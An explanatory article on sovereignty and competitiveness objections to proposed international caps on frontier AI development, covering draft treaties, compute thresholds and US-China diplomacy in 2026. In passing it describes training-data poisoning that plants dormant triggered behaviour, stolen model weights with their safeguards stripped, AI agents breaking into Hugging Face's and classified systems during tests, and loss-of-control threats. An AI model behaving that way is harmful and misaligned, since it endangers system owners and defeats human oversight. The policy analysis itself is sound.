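# Sovereignty and competitiveness objections to international limits on AI development

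## What limits are proposed and where governments stand

International limits on AI development are rules, agreed between states, that would cap, slow or forbid the building of the most powerful AI systems. Supporters include researchers, some heads of AI companies and a few legislators. They fear that AI could lead to the collapse of civilisation, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction, and that no country could contain such a catastrophe alone. Opponents' two main objections concern sovereignty and competitiveness. Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its own territory and its freedom from rules it has not accepted. The competitiveness objection is that a state that kept to the limits might fall behind one that did not. Supporters answer that the danger is shared, and large enough to outweigh both concerns. No such limits exist as of early December 2026,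 so the dispute is about draft treaties and the far more modest steps governments have taken.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as models improve. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, which several companies openly aim to build. Since September 2026, the US administration has used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, so an American official who speaks of an "SI dialogue" means talks about AI of every kind.

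Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data to adjust the model's internal settings. These calculations are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff at a given total, most often 10^24 FLOP in the drafts discussed here. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs just under 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed and would need about 32 years to reach 10^24, so large training runs use thousands of chips at once. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

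A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law, while a voluntary commitment creates no legal duty and can be dropped by whoever made it. The accord on "super intelligence" that six US technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters, the companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits what a company may build.

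An international rule can also bind states without limiting AI development. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, chiefly where public authorities use them, and must assess risks and offer remedies to people harmed. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, so a laboratory in a state that has ratified it could still train a model of any size. The convention asks its parties to consider whether some uses of AI deserve a moratorium or a ban.

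### Four kinds of limit

The simplest proposal is a cap on training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft that Miotti wrote while at the AI company Conjecture. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, above which states would ban both civilian and military AI systems. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so, read literally, it would apply to models that companies had already trained above the Moratorium Threshold.

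Some proposals would prohibit superintelligence, the feared result, rather than cap compute, an input to it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November 2026 that lawmakers should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence outright, according to VOA.

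A ban on a result, such as superintelligence, is hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell when someone is close to achieving it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. Under the draft, parties would therefore presume that any unauthorised development that breaks the numerical limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, even an outright ban depends on a compute threshold or something similar.

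A third approach is to agree to slow development to a pace that testing and oversight can match. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for something similar in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, his principles for legislation include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the speed of frontier development. A state would give up less by slowing development than by halting it, but a slowdown is harder to define because somebody has to set a baseline and judge whether development is slower.

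Bans on particular uses restrict what people do with AI models without restricting their development. For example, a rule that no AI system may launch a major military operation by itself would apply to armies using existing models but would not delay new ones. Governments find such bans the easiest limits to discuss, probably because they don't slow development. The only limit that the American and Chinese leaders have reportedly agreed on is a ban of this kind.

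### A worked example: the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. In November 2025, four members of its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a draft agreement combining a compute cap with a prohibition. The draft is far more detailed than Miotti's and shows what a state would be signing.

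Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The If Anyone Builds It draft is otherwise very similar but spreads power more widely, across a council of 15 with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate by region.

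The coalition would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would be monitored, while anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The upper limit is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a developer could not legally repeat that run. They admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set the limit low because setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

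The cap works only if the coalition knows where the chips are. Under the draft, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. A later section considers whether these checks would work. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the strict limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for seeking approval. Real runs would take longer because they seldom use the chips fully. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement much more easily than the strict limit.

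The restriction on research is the most unusual provision, and Scher and colleagues say they regret it. They include it because better algorithms would make a cap on computation less effective. On the historical trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what takes 10^24 FLOP now. A single invention can bring faster gains. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The coalition would therefore forbid research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, along with research that would defeat the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. A state that signed would have to restrict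 what some of its own scientists may study, which is a heavier demand than a limit on data centres.

The draft would let people go on using existing AI systems, and it explicitly exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. This is the clearest departure from Miotti, and it changes what a complying state gives up, because hospitals and firms would keep the tools they have and lose only future improvements.

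The restrictions could last for decades. The draft leaves open the conditions for lifting them, but suggests a research field with years of proven success at making AI systems do what people intend, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Violators and countries that stay outside the agreement would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI work.

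Scher and colleagues write that their proposed agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, burden industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency between governments, then tightening the limits in stages.

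### What governments have done

So far, the United States and China have agreed to the beginning of the first of those stages at most. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) traces the current talks to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety. Former American officials defended the talks as a source of information about China's advances and weaknesses, a reason that would hold even for someone who opposed any limit.

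US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI again in September, alongside trade, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. President Trump then received President Xi in Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

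US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) stated explicitly. Exchanging test methods might make a later agreement easier to write, but it leaves each side free to train whatever it likes in the meantime.

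Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. As quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026), he described the rule in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions", while the other is much narrower and forbids autonomy only in "major military actions". A written text would have settled which he meant, but VOA found no mention of the agreement in any statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even the wider version restricts only the use of AI, not its development. Bessent said that competition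 for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rules broke understandings between the two countries' leaders, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported. These export curbs are the only government measures in this sequence that slow a country's AI development, but Washington imposed them on a rival that does not accept them.

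Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but said its "bad elements" need careful management. Xi has asked for more rules, at least in general terms. Over the summer, according to Daily Sabah, he said AI should stay under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency-response systems. None of these measures amounts to a cap on AI development, and a government can want strict rules for AI products at home while it builds larger models as fast as it can.

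Other governments have pressed harder. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen on 18 November that the lack of global AI governance was an enormous risk and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reported that he wanted cooperation "at a minimum" to develop monitoring methods and share lessons from AI incidents. The Canadian account of his meeting with Xi included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

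Britain has gone furthest in proposing a plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, will adopt at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK lists the compact's four safeguards: human control with the power to intervene, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. In principle, a system of any capability could satisfy all four, though the human control requirement might restrict stronger models if developers could not meet it for them. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati report, stresses that the plan does not aim to stop development and remains a non-binding British proposal.

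The British government also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces dedicated domestic AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That legislation may therefore have to wait for an agreement that needs American and Chinese approval.

The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year and Burnham will take over the group's presidency. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says Burnham is expected to avoid any substantive move there and begin private talks instead.

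## The objection from national sovereignty

In arguments about AI, "sovereignty" can mean legal sovereignty, the sense used so far, or AI sovereignty, a state's practical ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, cites an index of nearly 130 national projects to gain this ability, across more than 50 countries, as of January 2026. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls AI sovereignty strong when every input, from chips and data to energy and engineers, is domestic, and weak when trusted allies control some inputs.

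A country can have the legal authority to regulate AI without having practical control over the computing behind it. Algeria's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). African parliaments can pass AI laws, but almost all of that capacity is outside their territory.

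An international cap on AI training would affect both kinds of sovereignty. It would put some of a state's decisions under rules shared with other states, and it would stop the state from building certain systems for itself. Opponents base four arguments on these effects, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

### Self-government

The United States argues more forcefully than any other government that a country's own voters should decide how to govern AI. At the same Security Council meeting, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Axios, 2025). He put his trust in citizens, statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He gave fuller reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact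 Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He warned other governments against joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

This argument is strong largely because AI affects so much of society. A treaty banning a nerve agent affects only a few laboratories, whereas a cap on AI training would influence which tools doctors, teachers, newspapers and armies have in ten years. In a democracy, people settle trade-offs of that size by electing politicians and removing them if the results are bad. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council that no electorate could remove would oversee limits on data centres and on what scientists may study.

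Kratsios objects to who makes the rules rather than to all regulation. In New Delhi, he said the administration wanted American legislators to write a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property, and he favoured rules for particular sectors and uses.

American policy on international AI rules has changed with elections. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the changes. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The Biden administration backed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI and the Council of Europe convention. The second Trump administration then turned against global governance altogether. Opponents of limits can say that this is how self-government should work, since voters chose a government with a different policy and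 got that policy. Supporters want a binding limit because it would hold when governments change, but that would also take a choice away from later voters. A later section considers how far a right to withdraw would restore that choice.

Some American statements of the objection are narrower than others. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered in October to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament body, calls efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and says that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". But it also calls compliance with arms control agreements "essential" and urges all states to hold violators accountable. The United States therefore accepts binding limits on some weapons, and a deal with China that created no central body might avoid this narrower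 objection.

At the APEC summit in November 2026, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence), besides "globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) noted his repeated warnings that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, a concern about competition more than about who makes the rules.

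The administration also pairs its argument with a low estimate of the danger. Kratsios told the Council that "so-called existential risk" was one of several "ideological fixations" that obstruct progress. The sovereignty argument could hold even if the risk were real, because voters might be entitled to take a risk that experts would avoid. But it works best for risks that fall on the people who vote. If one country's voters accepted an AI system that could harm everyone, people elsewhere would face the danger without having had a say. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who briefed the Council that day, warned governments against ceding sovereignty to AI companies or their models, which voters also cannot remove.

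### Discretion

If a treaty restricts "dangerous" AI systems or the "pace" of development, someone has to decide which systems are dangerous and what pace is too fast. Until then, a legislature might not know what it has agreed to. Opponents fear that an international body would interpret these terms broadly to widen its own powers.

*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion post in Dossier, attacks "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The post objects to the letter's "vague, subjective terms" and to a committee with discretionary power over the rate of progress. It predicts that the signatories would staff the committee themselves, since experts who disagreed would not want to join, and that they would favour rules that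 established companies could meet and their competitors could not. The post is a polemic that compares the committee's members to Soviet commissars, and it gives no evidence that anyone plans to appoint the signatories. But its worry about discretion holds up fairly well against the actual proposals.

Even a numerical threshold leaves a lot of discretion to whoever sets it. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, also calls for a binding agreement on loss of control and catastrophic misuse, but would apply it only to systems above 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The two proposals have overlapping aims, but their thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100, so a training run that the first would forbid could be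 unrestricted under the second.

The cap would also have to change as algorithms improve. If Scher and colleagues' ban on research failed to slow the trend they cite, the council would have to cut the cap to about a third of its previous level each year to hold capability steady. After five years the cap would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the council would be forbidding runs that anyone could carry out without permission when the treaty began. The council's reach could grow this much even if it acted in good faith.

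Stauffacher wants regular reviews of the threshold, but he would tie it to a short list of extreme risks so that it does not become "a vehicle for broader regulatory ambitions". His model is banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators set common standards for the few banks that could bring down the whole system and let each country keep its own rules for the rest. Regulators identify those banks partly by measuring their size and partly by judging, for example, how easily other banks could replace them, so an international body that followed this model would still have some discretion, although the model would limit it.

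Governments also disagree about who should exercise that discretion. Stauffacher would give the reviews to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. CSIS reported that many developing countries have stressed the right of states to shape that panel, while many Western governments want independent experts. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complains of growing Chinese influence over international governance. Russia complained at the Security Council that Western states hold too many Council seats, and it questioned whether AI as a general topic falls within the Council's mandate. The great powers, not only the United States, fear that a rival will control the interpretation.

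Drafters could reduce the problem by fixing the limits in the treaty text and requiring every party to approve a change. But the cap would then in effect loosen each year as algorithms improve, and any single government could block tightening it. The discretion argument is therefore strongest against proposals that make the limits easier to adjust, which are also the most likely to keep working.

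### Intrusion

States that agreed to a cap would want to check that the others were complying, and inspectors might have to enter sites that hold secret information. The monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft would cover practically every serious AI data centre. These hold companies' trained models and their customers' data, and some also serve armed forces. The US told the First Committee that it was integrating AI into its military.

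It is unusually easy to lose control of a trained model. Kurosaki explains that once its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them. A thief can remove the safeguards from the stolen copy while the original keeps working normally. He contrasts this with the 2015 theft of US government personnel records, which exposed information about more than 21 million people, because a rival that steals weights gains the capability itself rather than information about a country's capabilities. An intruder could also corrupt a model's training data so that the model learns hidden, harmful behaviour, which may stay dormant until a particular trigger appears.

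International law gives states less protection against foreign hacking than they might expect. According to Kurosaki, the African Union holds that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the US has avoided taking a clear position, because the rule would restrict both countries' own spying. Kurosaki is writing about hacking, and a treaty inspection would be authorised, but an inspector's government could later use what it had learned to break into an American data centre and copy a model. On Kurosaki's account, the US would have no clear basis for calling that intrusion a breach of its sovereignty.

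States may also need to keep the locations of their chips secret. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 on the grounds that their computing power supported one side's military operations. Outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A register of the location and size of every large cluster, which would help a treaty body count chips, would also help an enemy choose targets.

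Governments have usually avoided this kind of exposure by leaving military AI out of international agreements and talks. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, and the UN's annual dialogue on AI governance, which began in 2025, excludes military uses. A cap with the same exemption would be far less intrusive, but a government could then evade it by moving its largest training runs into military facilities.

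The objection is strongest against visits that give inspectors access to models and code. It is weaker against checks that only count chips or measure electricity, because these reveal less. The Dossier post adds that inspectors could never verify what companies do in a country as large and closed as China. If so, open countries would reveal more about themselves than they learned about closed ones.

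### Inequality

In the many countries that don't build frontier AI, the fear is that limits would make a temporary disadvantage permanent. Stauffacher cites a UN advisory body's September 2024 count, which found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. The count is two years old and predates the UN dialogue, which is open to every country, but it still shows how often a minority of states has written AI rules without the rest.

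The details of a cap could make this worse. Scher and colleagues' draft would apply the same cap to China and Brazil, but a Chinese company could keep using DeepSeek-R1, which took more computation to train than the cap would allow, while Brazil could not lawfully train a model on that scale. Miotti's older draft, which bans possession as well as development, would treat the two countries more equally, but it would also take away tools that people already use.

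Dependence on another country's AI can mean losing access to it, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to involve a way around Fable's safeguards. It thought the problem was minor and said the action fell short of a transparent, fair process. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according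 to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

For 18 days, one government's order decided whether customers around the world could use these models. No treaty was involved, so the episode cannot show that a treaty would cause such dependence, but it shows why a country might want to be able to build a substitute, which a cap could forbid. An earlier American policy, the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", openly ranked countries. As Frazier describes it, the rule gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to American chips, capped sales to most of the world and effectively barred about 25 adversaries. The Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, and Kratsios reminded his audience in New Delhi that it had put India in a "supposed second tier".

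Several governments raised the same concern at the Security Council. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", Pakistan's defence minister said AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected to a few countries and companies holding so much power over everyone else. But these speakers wanted more international governance. Pakistan wanted it anchored in the UN, and Sierra Leone cited this concentration of power as a reason for a global framework. For them, inequality is a reason to demand a say in the rules and a share of the benefits. It would become a reason to refuse international limits only if they got neither.

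Stauffacher thinks most countries would reject any binding regime that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them". He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions on weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never fully delivered, so he wants access to AI to come early and with real funding. Some of this access already exists, because China releases several of its leading models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. He also doubts that most countries need to train frontier models, since adapting an open one to local languages, farming or medicine brings most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. That weakens the inequality argument as long as someone keeps releasing good open models, though countries that relied on them would still depend on decisions made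 elsewhere.

### How governments use the word

American officials invoke legal sovereignty to reject global rules, and they also use the idea of AI sovereignty to sell American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarised Kratsios's message in New Delhi as rejecting global governance in pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios defined this as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's people. He said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and invited governments to buy American systems while their own companies caught up. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House official, considers this kind of offer close to a contradiction. IAPP reported that he asked how a country could be sovereign if a foreign firm ran the system for it.

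Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, introduced another version, "innovation sovereignty", at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology and supply chains. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said the real measure of sovereignty was the ability to "contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". By that measure, any cap on development reduces a country's sovereignty, even if the country freely agreed to it. Helberg urged countries to specialise and rely on trusted partners instead of building everything themselves. He spoke on 25 June, while the order barring foreigners from Anthropic's two models was still in force.

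China supports international governance of AI and insists on state sovereignty in the same documents. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for respect for other countries' national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, it also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, with norms that rest on broad consensus and respect each country's policies. At the Security Council in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the UN should play "a central role" and attacked "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS reads as a reference to American export controls. CSIS thinks Beijing sees UN governance partly as a way to blunt the American lead.

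The next day Ma said that governance should uphold "sovereign equality" and the right of all countries to develop AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). Such a right is easily compatible with shared standards and help for poorer countries, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on large training runs unless states agree that the right stops at some level of danger. In his speech to the Council, Ma called for AI to remain under human control but proposed no cap. Beijing's support for a UN role is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on development.

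In July 2026 China also founded an institution outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Caixin Global (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. In its account of the signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, dismissed both WAICO and the UN at the Pax Silica summit, speaking of "the myth of AI global governance".

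Middle powers, influential states that lead neither side of the rivalry, mostly use "AI sovereignty" to mean that no foreign government or company could cut off their access to AI. To achieve this, France has backed the company Mistral as a national champion, while Switzerland has produced a fully open model called Apertus. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, told the Security Council that trying to reverse technological progress was neither possible nor realistic, and that countries should compete for their own interests while cooperating for everyone's benefit.

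Other countries align with more than one side. On 15 November 2026 Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and five other countries joined the US in signing a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Two weeks later Britain's prime minister proposed the Manchester Compact, the kind of shared international framework that the US government says it opposes.

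## The objection from competitiveness

A government could accept that a treaty respects its sovereignty and still refuse to sign, because it expects the treaty to leave it weaker than a rival. The rival might never join, might join and cheat, or might gain more from the deal. Any government could raise this objection, but the best-known versions of it come from Americans worried about China.

### Losing to China

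President Trump made this objection briefly in Ireland in September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Associated Press, gives the wording as "whoever wins with AI wins".

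Trump sounded more open to regulation two months later, in an interview with Ross Douthat. It took place at the White House on the Friday after the midterm elections, in which Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported him saying that he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

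According to *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Lautier's French account of the broadcast, Douthat challenged Trump twice. When Trump said that China had no guardrails, Douthat replied that it had those of a totalitarian state. When Douthat mentioned that some industry leaders see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people say. Trump may be wrong about China's guardrails and still have a point, because rules about what a chatbot may say need not slow the training of stronger models. His position is also compatible with a limit that slows China equally.

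In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, a January 2025 article on the legal and security site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer make a fuller case against binding agreements. They consider technological dominance a key part of American national security. They argue that if the United States accepted limits, other countries would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. They welcome talks about AI safety but think it would be foolish for the country to "tie its own hands".

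This way of thinking about AI took hold in Washington before ChatGPT existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of its influence to the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that policymakers feared China would gain "unspecified advantages" by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Opponents of limits can, however, name several such advantages.

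### Investment, talent and firms

Suppose one country caps AI training and others don't. Its leading companies can no longer build their next models at home. Investors who expected to profit from those models put their money into companies abroad, and engineers who want to work on the most capable systems move there too. The foreign companies sell better products, earn more and spend the earnings on larger training runs. After a few years the complying country has to buy its AI from them. Even if it then lifts the cap, it may lack the people and firms to catch up quickly.

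The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, warns that overly restrictive American rules could drive talent and investment to rivals. Losing even a few hundred people might matter, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance general AI. American engineers probably wouldn't move to China in large numbers, but they could move to a third country outside the agreement.

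Customers could leave faster than engineers, because they already have alternatives. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Fortune figures showing that Chinese open models made up a larger share of last year's downloads than American ones, at 41%, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models. By one company's measurements, some of these models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models.

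The same figures also suggest that a cap might hurt competitiveness less than opponents fear. If a cheaper model can do three-quarters of the work, many customers don't need the most capable one. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Under a limit on training, companies could still do that with existing models, though they would eventually run out of new uses for them.

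Opponents also appeal to history. The Hoover Institution points to nineteenth-century China, whose government accepted Western technology only selectively and suffered war, economic stagnation and lost sovereignty as a result. But China fell behind countries that kept industrialising. The example is therefore a good reason not to stop alone, but it has little bearing on an agreement under which the other powers stop too.

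A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its American competitors, just as opponents of limits expect a country to lose them to China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that wanted a slowdown to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as Garekar reported. But if the competitiveness objection is right about countries, these companies have a good reason to ask for rules that apply to all of them.

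### Military power

Opponents of limits think AI is becoming central to war, where being slightly behind could mean defeat rather than the smaller profits it means in most industries. McBride and Thierer write that AI already helps the United States to strengthen its cyber defences, develop autonomous weapons and run its defence workforce more efficiently. Intelligence agencies also collect far more material than their analysts can read, so the agency with the better model may notice preparations for an attack that its rival misses.

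Cyber operations show most clearly why a short lag might matter. A model that is better at finding software flaws can find ones the other side doesn't know about, so its owner can repair its own systems and break into the rival's before the rival has a comparable model. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". If a model can do that in hours, a country that gets it six months before its rival has plenty of time to use it. The essay quotes Rudd in support of a ban, since a model this dangerous is also alarming in the hands of the country that built it.

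In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Raus argues that Americans need the best available AI to defend themselves against such attacks, and that a ban would leave them exposed while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept improving their models.

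Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, applies this reasoning to the armed forces. An article on Lawfare quotes him calling military AI a race in which "speed wins". He said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. His claim is most plausible for systems whose failures an army could survive and correct.

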